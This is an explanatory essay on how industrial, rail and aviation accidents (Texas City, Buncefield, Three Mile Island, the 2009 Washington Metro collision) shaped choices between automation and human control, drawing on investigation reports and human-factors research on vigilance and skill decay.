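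The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that even with good instruments, BP was relying on people to act correctly and in time. The Board cites an industry body's ranking of safeguards, which puts passive ones first (such as storing less of a dangerous substance), active ones second (such as emergency shutdown systems) and written procedures last. Operators may be tired or busy when they need a procedure, as the tower's operators were.

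The U.S. Chemical Safety Board nevertheless made recommendations about people as well as machinery. It wanted BP to fit distillation towers with several level indicators and automatic controls against overfilling, and to display the balance between what goes in and out. It also wanted an extra control-room operator and experienced supervision during startups, up-to-date procedures, and simulator training for abnormal situations. The Board asked the federal safety regulator to make companies assess how job and budget cuts affect safety.

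The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that BP promised to get rid of the type of vent stack involved and to move trailers out of hazardous areas. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers close to the stack. These changes would reduce the harm from an overfilled tower even if every level reading were wrong.

Nine months after the explosion, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup with its outlet closed. Its level transmitter had failed even though it was new, and two pressure indicators that might have revealed the problem were out of order, so nobody could check the transmitter against another instrument. Flames shot out of two furnaces.

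### Buncefield

Two days before the Whiting incident, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at Buncefield and caused an explosion that injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days.

Unlike the tower at Texas City, the tank had an automatic shutdown. A gauge showed the level on a screen and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent switch, set higher still, was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck, and the three alarms did not sound because they depended on its reading. The independent switch also failed, and the tank began to overflow at 5:37 a.m.

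The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and a padlock was supposed to hold it horizontal afterwards. If the lever dropped any lower, it disabled the switch. The lower position was useful only for detecting low liquid levels, which Tank 912 did not need. The installers thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Nobody at the depot knew that the padlock mattered, so testing the switch could leave it disabled.

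The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, so there was plenty of warning. This rate, about once a week, was thousands of times the failure rate in the worked example. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, who never found the cause. Many of the faults were never entered in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

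Software could have detected that the tank was filling while the gauge showed no change in level. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function on the gauge that compared the actual change in a tank's level with the expected change and could raise an alarm. The settings for Tank 912 were wrong that night, and operators had not been using the function properly. Boeing's newer monitors for the 737 MAX use a similar idea.

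The supervisors had two and a half hours between the jam and the overflow, far longer than any of the pilots in the earlier cases had before losing control, but they lacked information and a direct way to act. They could not see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines, and shortly before the explosion the flow into the depot rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A red emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. To stop a delivery through either of those two pipelines, a supervisor would have had to phone another terminal or use an alarm point on a neighbouring site.

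The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for automatic overfill protection that met IEC 61511 and was physically and electrically separate from the ordinary gauge. It also said the site receiving the fuel should have final control over filling, so that its staff could stop a delivery without outside help. The Competent Authority later stressed that overfill protection should not depend on an operator answering an alarm. The switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, which prevents the mistake without training.

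The Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. It also mentions the fuel storage standards that regulators, companies and unions developed together after the accident.

### Where each accident led

The reforms mix automation and human authority, but in different proportions. The entries for Texas City combine the Board's recommendations with BP's own commitments.

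| Accident | Reform | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Direct indication of valve position | New instrument that informs people |
| Three Mile Island | Earlier automatic reactor shutdowns | Added automation |
| Three Mile Island | Safety display and control-room reviews | Better displays |
| Three Mile Island | Procedures that need no diagnosis, with training | Symptom-based procedures and training |
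| Texas City | Several level indicators and automatic overfill controls | New instruments and added automation |
| Texas City | Display of flows in and out | Better displays |
| Texas City | Extra staff at startup and simulator training | Staffing and training |
| Texas City | No open vent stacks, trailers farther away | Passive protection |
| Buncefield | Separate automatic overfill shutdown | Added automation |
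| Buncefield | Receiving site can stop a delivery | Restored authority |
| Buncefield | Pin on the switch lever | Better hardware |

A technical difference between reactors and petrol tanks may explain why the nuclear and petrol reforms differed. Closing a valve on a petrol tank leaves it safe indefinitely. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so operators or automatic systems must cool it for days, possibly while other equipment is failing. Designers can specify the right automatic response to a full tank in advance, but not to every combination of faults in a reactor, so well-informed operators are more valuable at a nuclear plant.

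The petrol reforms fit the claim that engineers respond to failure with more automation, but the engineers had good reasons. At both Texas City and Buncefield, people had hours to act, but the false readings gave them little reason to. An independent switch would have worked without anyone becoming suspicious. British investigators had already recommended such a system after an explosion at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, in July 1994. That accident, like the one at Texas City, involved an overfilled distillation tower with a closed outlet, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that its lessons had been addressed to BP among others.

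### When sensors produce too many alarms

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and respond. Investigators also found that the alarms were poorly prioritized and that the displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

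Operators at Three Mile Island had faced the same problem 15 years earlier. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even before the accident. With that many lit on an ordinary day, an operator was unlikely to notice the one that mattered.

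Adding sensors can overload operators with alarms. A new sensor can easily add four (high, very high, low and very low), and each costs almost nothing to set up in a computerized control room. A single fault disturbs many measurements at once, so the alarms arrive together, when operators have the least time to read them.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published widely used guidance in 1999. Under this guidance, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation. After a major upset, fewer than ten in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was about 250 in ten minutes. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and an international one, IEC 62682, in 2014. These standards reserve the word "alarm" for a condition that needs a timely response from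 an operator. Plants that apply this definition review each alarm and delete or downgrade those that require no action, which reduces the demands on operators without removing any sensors.

A low alarm count isn't enough, though. At Texas City, the high-level alarm that did work came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion about ten hours later. It was correct, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point, so it didn't indicate anything unusual. At Buncefield, supervisors used the alarms to run the depot, which was reasonably safe only as long as the gauge worked. They let tanks fill until an alarm sounded, and when space was short, they sometimes let the level rise past the highest of the gauge's three alarms.

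### Can redundancy make a plant more dangerous?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to intervene. Safety devices can contribute to these accidents, in his view, because each one adds connections that designers may not foresee. In 1966, a piece of metal lining that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

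The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and in later work. He describes three ways a backup can do harm. It can introduce a failure that brings down the rest of the system, lead people to neglect a task because they assume someone else is covering it, or encourage an organization to take more risk because it feels protected.

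Buncefield is good evidence for the last two. The Competent Authority describes how the depot relied more on the independent switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. It says the design, installation and upkeep of the switch "gave a false sense of security". Supervisors might have watched the tank more closely if they had known that the gauge had no working backup. But at least one of them did not trust the equipment and had asked for a second independent switch.

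Reliability engineers reply that they already account for shared failures with the factor *β*, and that with *β* at 5 percent, three sensors are still 15 times better than one. They can also reduce *β* by using different types of sensor and keeping the equipment apart. On the Lufthansa A321, where two frozen vanes outvoted the healthy one, a measurement that did not rely on a vane in the airstream would have been more useful than a fourth vane. The engineers argue that Buncefield had no real redundancy to criticize, because the depot's second layer of protection did not work.

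The formula gives a rough estimate of how much neglect would make Sagan right. Suppose that having three sensors makes a company careless about testing them. With *β* at 5 percent, the interval between tests would have to grow from one year to about six and a half before the three became as unreliable as a single sensor tested yearly. That margin is wide for a well-run plant but too narrow for some, since the sight glass at Texas City had been useless for years and the gauge at Buncefield was failing every week.

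Perrow's point about complexity is harder to settle with a formula, because *β* can't represent an interaction that nobody has thought of. The risk depends largely on what the designers add. A float switch that closes a valve can go wrong in few unexpected ways, though even that one had a lever with a dangerous position. The A330's filter, which used averages, stored values and timers, could go wrong in many more, and engineers took 17 years to discover one of them.

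## Can people who are given back control still use it?

Giving control back to people helps only if they still have the time, information, skill and working controls to use it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation tends to take some of these away, and later research on pilots supports much of the argument. The Washington Metro offers a longer test, because its operators drove trains by hand for more than 15 years after a 2009 collision before it returned to automatic driving.

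### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

After the accident at Three Mile Island, some managers, designers and regulators wanted to take operators out of dangerous systems altogether, because operators had made mistakes there. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 paper that borrows its title from the original, counts Bainbridge's among the works that explained why this would make matters worse. The argument runs as follows:

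1. Designers see operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems.
2. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
3. People who only watch lose their skill. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. An unpractised one overshoots and corrects, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy adjustment.
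4. They also lose track of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time.
5. The machine usually hands over when something is already wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual and less other work.

Owners install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, yet they expect a person to check those decisions. An operator can't follow a fast computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

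Bainbridge also worried that future operators would lack the experience of running a process by hand, which many operators of automated plants in 1983 had from earlier in their careers. Some operators may have sensed this loss of experience. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### Remedies that add automation and practice

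Summaries of the paper often leave out its remedies, several of which call for more automation. The right choice depends largely on how quickly a failure does harm:

- If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically.
- If a failure does harm within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the harm would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
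- If people have a little longer, they can buy time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.
- If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and then act.

A petrol tank belongs in the first group, and the five-second pitch-down on JetBlue 1230 belongs in the second. The memorized first steps of the 737 MAX's runaway-stabilizer procedure are an attempt at the third.

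Bainbridge also recommended alarms that monitor other alarms, and machines whose failures are obvious, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot did on the ice-covered ATR-72. To preserve their skill, operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. But simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses.

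Perhaps the final irony, according to the paper, is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why an organization might spend less instead. Skilled people add less while an automatic checker works well, so the organization has less reason to pay for their practice. In one example, an organization with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, and one with the weakest catches 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the first organization catches only 21.5 percent and the second catches 75 percent. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace, but the incentive is plausible.

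### How well people watch reliable machines

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after about half an hour. Many later experiments have found the same decline.

Reliable automation can also make people worse at noticing its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers became much worse at noticing the system's failures after about 20 minutes if its reliability never changed, but did better if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures well in both conditions. Other laboratories have since found that busy people check dependable automation too little. Most of these experiments last hours, though, so they are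 weaker evidence about people who watch the same machine for years.

Strauch cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system than when monitoring an automatic one. But Ephrath and Young (1981), whose work Bainbridge describes, found that the advantage depended on workload. People performed better by hand when they had one simple thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that manual control helps only if the person still has attention to spare.

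Experience does not fully protect people either. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, and follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions had not prevented this. People who approve an AI agent's actions face a similar difficulty.

### What happens to pilots' skills

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments, which are skills a crew needs when automation acts on false data.

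Sixteen pilots in one type of aircraft is a small sample, but the result is consistent with a 1998 review, cited by Gan and Gan, which found that cognitive and accuracy-based skills fade faster with disuse than physical ones.

Physical handling also depends on practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise manual approach to landing. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had also linked manual handling to recent flying in an earlier simulator study. These results don't contradict Casner's, because a pilot can fly safely by hand and still be less precise than a colleague who does it every week. However, both studies compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, so differences in their jobs or aircraft may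 explain part of the difference in performance.

Doctors at several colonoscopy centres found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of procedures before the centres introduced an AI detection aid. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the procedures they performed without the aid. Loss of practice could explain the decline, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

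In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually, and that it had no process for making sure pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it.

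US rules set minimums for recent experience. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. They also take an annual operating test, which is more useful than counting shifts because an operator can work a quiet shift without diagnosing anything.

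### The collision near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a track circuit, the equipment that detects whether a train is on a given stretch of track.

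A transmitter at one end of the stretch sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, the system treats the track as empty. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the track as occupied. A broken wire also stops the signal, which delays trains but does not endanger them.

The circuit near Fort Totten failed in a way this design did not cover. Its transmitter produced an unwanted oscillation that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. The receiver responded to it as it would to the real signal and reported empty track even when a train was there. Five days before the accident, technicians had replaced a part and raised the transmitter's power to make the circuit work. This also strengthened the false signal, and from then on the circuit missed almost every train.

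Most trains rolled on to the next circuit, which detected them. On 22 June, one train entered the faulty circuit slowly because of traffic ahead. When the circuit stopped detecting it, the system stopped sending it a permitted speed. The train's equipment treated the missing speed as zero, so the train stopped entirely inside the faulty stretch. The system then gave the train behind a permitted speed of 55 mph, and that train, which was in automatic mode, accelerated.

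The operator of the stopped train was driving by hand, against the rules, because he doubted that the automatic system would stop correctly at stations. Driving by hand did not protect him from the train behind. It may have contributed slightly to the accident, because he was driving well below the permitted speed and a slow train was more likely to stop inside the faulty circuit, though an automatic train could also have entered the circuit slowly in heavy traffic.

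Staff in the control centre had no independent view because their screens showed the same false data. The system also produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, which cleared without anyone responding.

Four years earlier, another circuit had failed to detect trains in the tunnel near Rosslyn station. One operator, whose train was in automatic mode, saw a train ahead, applied the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short of it. Engineers replaced the equipment and developed a better test, in which technicians connect the rails in the middle of a circuit as well as near its end. Done properly, that test would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test.

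### How long the operator had to brake

The operator of the moving train pressed the emergency brake, but investigators could not determine when. A curve and a fence limited the view, so the operator could see part of the stopped train from 1,180 feet away but could not see all of it until 470 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that if the operator had braked at 470 feet, the train would still have hit the stopped one at about 24 mph, and if the operator had braked three seconds later, at about 44 mph.

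These figures allow a rough estimate of the last moment at which braking would have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a train's speed falls by the same amount with every foot it travels. If the train was moving at 55 mph:

- Over 470 feet, the square falls from 55² = 3,025 to 24² = 576, or by about 5.2 per foot.
- To reach zero, the train needs 3,025 / 5.2, or about 580 feet.

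The operator therefore had to start braking at least 110 feet before the stopped train was in full view. The moving train covered the 600 feet between the first glimpse and that point in a little over seven seconds. Its actual speed and braking probably varied, so this estimate could be off by a second or two.

Seven seconds was plenty of time to press a button, but the operator first had to recognize, from a partial view around a curve, that the other train was standing still and that the automatic system was wrong. Until then, everything had looked normal. The train had stopped, the operator had told passengers there was another train ahead, and after a short wait the train had moved off, as it would have if the track had cleared.

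### What manual driving changed

The Metro switched to manual driving shortly after the crash, but this did not remove the fault. One part of the system detects trains and limits their speed, and another drives them. The first part is the same in manual and automatic modes, according to *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024), a presentation by WMATA, the authority that runs the Metro. If a track circuit failed to detect a train, an operator driving by hand could receive the same false permission to go at 55 mph. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) notes that the automatic driving function turned out not to be at fault and stayed off while the authority dealt with other safety problems.

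Driving by hand may have kept operators more alert, as Wickens and Kessel's experiments suggest. But it gave them no information about the track beyond what they could see through the windscreen.

The repairs to the track circuits dealt with the false data directly. Soon after the accident, technicians found the oscillation in 208 circuits and corrected the eight in which it exceeded a new limit. The National Transportation Safety Board told WMATA to remove all equipment of that generation, test the circuits regularly and develop real-time warnings of lost trains. By September 2024, WMATA had replaced the old circuits with a newer model and changed its maintenance to follow the manufacturer's procedures.

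WMATA gave several reasons for returning to automatic driving. Manual operation had led to more trains passing red signals and more doors opening on the wrong side, although the presentation gives no counts. Since August 2024, operators had been pointing at signals and other important objects and naming them aloud, which WMATA credits with preventing about 85 percent of errors. A 2022 review by other transit agencies had concluded that automatic driving would improve safety.

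WMATA estimated that automatic driving would also take 3.9 minutes off the 70-minute trip along the Red Line. Automatic doors and a return to the trains' original design speeds would bring the total saving to 7.4 minutes, or 11 percent.

### The return to automatic driving

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the whole network by 15 June 2025. Trains soon began to overrun stations, or stop beyond the intended point, more often. *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025), an inspection report by the Metro's independent regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, records 13 overruns in June 2024, when operators drove every train, and 580 in June 2025, about 45 times as many. June 2025 may not be typical, because three lines had only just switched over that month.

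In WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, describes overruns as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. He said the Red Line had 30 in April 2025, which meant that 99.99 percent of stops were accurate. The commission was more concerned and had refused for a time to let WMATA extend automatic driving to other lines. Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025) reports that about 38 percent of the first 217 overruns were by three or more cars. An overrun doesn't normally risk a collision, because the protection system still keeps trains apart, but it could endanger passengers if the doors opened where there was no platform.

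WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025) describes one cause of station overruns, a "station stop cancel" button that lets operators override the automatic system. Operators sometimes pressed it by mistake, and the train could then run past the station. When the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission approved automatic driving on the last three lines, it required WMATA to disable the button on the newest trains and asked for a review of operators' training. Other fixes changed the automation, such as lowering the approach speed at Arlington Cemetery from 65 to 50 mph. The commission's *7K Railcar Software 6.2 Observation Run Inspection* (2025) describes an overnight test in November 2025 of new software for the same trains.

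Automatic trains did better than operators at red signals, but operators still drove in the most difficult conditions. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) reports that no automatic train passed a red signal in the first six months, though only one line was automatic for most of that time. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overruns* (2024) lists situations in which WMATA considered manual driving safest, including slippery rails, work crews on the track, movements in rail yards, and trains in both directions sharing one track. A fair comparison would count red signals passed per thousand signals approached, in similar conditions.

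This division of work also leaves operators in the position Bainbridge described. They drive in bad weather and around work crews, but get less practice on ordinary trips. WMATA's initial training for automatic operation included a day in the classroom and four hours in a simulator, and operators had to score 100 percent on the assessment. Driving in yards and work zones should preserve some of their skill, but it will give them little practice at stopping a full train at a wet platform.

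Operators near a work zone also need a working radio to take over, because they must contact the control centre to switch to manual mode. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026) records 2025 audit findings that the Metro lacked a reliable radio system and had too few controllers.

The Metro's permanent repair was better train detection, and manual driving was temporary, though it lasted 15 years. That fits the claim that engineers favour automation, but WMATA also had evidence of the drawbacks of manual driving. Associated Press' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) reports that Washington officials have advanced a plan that could go further and put computers in full control of one line, although this would take years.

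### When a takeover can work

The cases so far show how much four of the requirements for human authority matter in practice:

| Condition | People who had it | People who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | A Qantas crew in December 2008 switched off a faulty unit after 28 seconds, before the nose dropped | The pitch-down on JetBlue 1230 was over in about five seconds |
| Independent information | Technicians on the ground could see all three angle-of-attack readings from the Lufthansa A321 | Supervisors at Buncefield could not see the flow in two of their three pipelines |
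| Current skill | The captain of Qantas 72 used small stick inputs, a habit from the navy | The crew of Air France 447 did not recover from a stall at high altitude |
| A usable override | The operator near Rosslyn had an emergency brake that stopped the train | The cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 stopped the trim motor but left the nose-down trim in place |

Designers should first check whether a person would have enough time to prevent harm. The person has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and use the control, and then the machine has to respond. If the machine's response alone takes too long, training the person will not help. At Fort Totten, a train moving at 55 mph needed about 14 seconds to stop after the brakes went on.

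Better information and practice can shorten the other steps, as a fault message and a new procedure did for the Qantas crew in December 2008. On the Metro, a warning that a train had just disappeared from the system's records could have prompted an operator to stop before the other train came into view. Such a warning would need more automation, but its purpose would be to give the operator enough time to brake.

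More time does not make up for a missing control or missing information, as Buncefield showed. Skill has limits too. An experienced Metro operator who trusted a false speed command could have reached the curve at Fort Totten as fast as a new operator.

An organization can check whether its staff still meet these conditions. Gan and Gan propose testing how many errors people detect when the automatic checker is unavailable, and repeating the test to see how quickly the skill fades. For a train operator, a similar test would be a simulator run in which the display shows a permitted speed of 55 mph but a train is stopped around the curve.

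## Why do designers so often choose more automation?

Manufacturers, regulators and operators may respond to a failure with more automation because they see people as the unreliable part, or because software is easier to certify than human behaviour. They may also want to save on training or avoid legal liability. Or the added automation may be safer. Each explanation predicts somewhat different decisions, so they can be tested against documented decisions.

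### Distrust of people

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors (the study of how people work with machines), wrote of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the field never gave up this view. They think its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) are all used to suppress variation in how people work. In their view, systems depend on that variation because designers can't foresee exactly what the work will involve. They cite a study of heart surgery in which staff had to relabel channels, reset sensors and rebuild the display of a new patient monitor before each operation to get what they came to call the "normal" screen.

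The aviation cases only partly support Hollnagel and Dekker. The captain of Qantas 72 made small stick inputs, a habit his airline had not taught him, and this probably helped. The pilot of Air France 447 also did something no designer had planned for, and it stalled the aircraft. Their paper gives no way to estimate whether such variation in pilots' actions saves flights more often than it causes crashes.

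Some people in the aviation industry distrusted pilots. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a 1986 press report that the new Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) cites a 1997 Airbus presentation that blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft".

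Accident statistics can encourage this attitude because they leave out the failures that crews handle successfully. Woods and Sarter note that human performance contributes to about 70 or 75 percent of aviation mishaps, which some people take as a reason to remove the human. But if equipment fails on 1,000 flights and crews handle all but ten of the failures, the statistics will include only those ten flights, all as accidents involving crew error.

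A 1993 Boeing study found that pilots could have prevented more accidents by following procedures than by any other strategy it examined. But FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) points out that the study did not consider how many accidents crews had prevented by departing from procedures.

Distrust of human operators does not explain the original design of MCAS, because Boeing expected too much of pilots. It also does not explain why regulators responded to mistakes by operators at Three Mile Island mostly by giving operators better information.

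### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues that accidents critics often blame on "overautomation" are the fault of automation that gives people too little feedback. In 1985, for example, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

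Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. Both arrangements are automatic from the captain's point of view, but a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have looked for the cause.

In a second case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The silence did not alarm the first officer, because the captain rarely answered the first officer's calls anyway. When United Airlines had captains in a simulator pretend to be subtly incapacitated, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

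The crew of the 747 could in theory have noticed the problem, because the autopilot turned the control wheel. But such cues are easy to miss. Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of a similar incident, in which fuel leaked from one wing and the autopilot held the aircraft level. The second officer did not notice the turned wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

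Designers leave out feedback for pilots partly because the machine works without it. If a customer orders an autopilot that keeps the wings level, the designer's job is done once the wings stay level. The Lufthansa A321 fits this explanation because its computers used angle-of-attack readings that the pilots could see only indirectly.

Norman thought that automation should become either less or more intelligent. In 1989 it could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormal situation or explain what it was doing. A programmer could easily write a warning for one known problem, such as growing pressure on the control wheel, but nobody knew how to make a machine detect and describe problems in general. Adding alarms would not solve this, because each one only showed that a single value had crossed a threshold.

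Norman's argument supports more automation, as long as it keeps people informed. Boeing's "AOA FAIL" message is a modest example. But Norman's evidence is three incidents and a thought experiment, which can't show how often better feedback would be enough. The crew of Air France 447 did not respond to a clear stall warning, and the pitch-down on JetBlue 1230 was over before any message could have helped.

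### Cracks to be patched, or a deeper problem?

Woods and Sarter studied what they call automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did. Pilots described these incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediate command from the crew.
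- The crew has an incomplete or mistaken idea of how it works.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews usually discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have had little time to recover.

Woods and Sarter think such incidents share a common cause, poor coordination between people and machines, rather than being "cracks to be patched" in otherwise excellent designs. A manufacturer can patch almost any single incident by moving a display, issuing a bulletin or adding a warning. But patching one incident at a time can make coordination worse, because every new alarm or display competes with the others for the crew's attention.

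This also suggests that designers may not consciously choose more automation. Each customer wants certain features and each incident seems to require another safeguard, so the modes accumulate. Pilots have to learn all the modes or avoid the ones they never learned.

Some designers told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Others said they had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with an earlier design, control costs or meet a deadline. Woods and Sarter paraphrase these comments without counting them, so it is unclear which attitude was more common. A change of attitude alone would not remove the constraints that the second group described.

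The FAA published its 1996 study after the crew and autopilot of an Airbus A300-600 took conflicting actions and the plane crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The study found similar weaknesses in aircraft from Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The FAA team called for "system solutions, not just point solutions". Woods and Sarter both took part in the study, so it is not independent support for their argument. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint government and industry body, made another 18 recommendations on flight-deck systems.

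The A330's history supports both sides. In 1991 Airbus fixed a voting problem and, in doing so, created the flaw behind Qantas 72, as Woods and Sarter might have predicted. But the later repair removed the rule that had let the false data through. The flaw was fixable, even if the design process that produced it also needed attention.

### What a regulator can verify

One reason designers choose more automation is that software is easier to test than a pilot procedure. A regulator can run the same software test a thousand times and expect the same result, but a procedure has to work for thousands of pilots, some of them tired or surprised. Boeing could check its new angle-of-attack monitors against a huge number of old flight records, but only a handful of airline crews tested the revised MAX in the simulator.

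The FAA team found that regulators lacked good methods for assessing human performance. US design rules for airliners dealt mainly with the crew's workload, not with whether a design might lead pilots into error. Manufacturers therefore had a clearer standard to meet when they proposed a software change than when they proposed relying on pilots.

If certification drives the choice, we would expect procedures to come first and software to replace them later, as happened with the A330 after Qantas 72. Pilots can use a new procedure within days, so it makes a good stopgap, but regulators find it harder to establish how reliably pilots will follow a procedure than how reliably software will work.

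Certification doesn't explain why MAX pilots kept their new training, or why EASA kept the blocked-probe procedure in 2015. Software is also harder to verify than it seems. Tests can show that a program meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are complete. Regulators had certified both the A330's faulty filter and L104.

Regulation can also discourage change of any kind. Woods and Sarter describe a climate in which manufacturers defend a design by pointing out that the regulator approved it before, and changing it creates financial and legal risk. This protects existing automation but also makes it harder to add more.

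### Training and who pays for it

Software is often cheaper than training because an airline pays for it once. For an airline with 5,000 pilots and 500 aircraft, giving every pilot an extra eight-hour simulator session would take 40,000 hours a year. Loading new software would take 1,500 hours in total, at three hours per aircraft, the FAA's estimate for removing L104. The manufacturer also has to develop and certify the software, but it can spread that cost over every airline that uses it.

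Training managers told Woods and Sarter that a new system "takes more time than we have for training people". Some taught pilots only a basic set of modes and left them to learn the rest on ordinary flights. When training methods improved, economic pressure led airlines to shorten the course instead of teaching more in the same time.

This pressure can affect the design itself, as the 737 MAX shows. Hollnagel and Dekker say Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s should need no extra training, and that this insistence was directly implicated in the crashes. Airlines also had reason to want this, because pilots who can move easily between similar aircraft are cheaper to schedule. The FAA team had already found airlines using one aircraft type's procedures on another for uniformity, even when those procedures did not suit the second aircraft.

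Cost also affects what equipment airlines buy. The manufacturer often pays for a repair that a regulator orders, but the airline often pays for one that the manufacturer only recommends, and may have to buy features it doesn't want in the same package. According to the FAA team, airlines were unlikely to adopt improvements that had no clear economic benefit unless an accident or serious incident forced them to.

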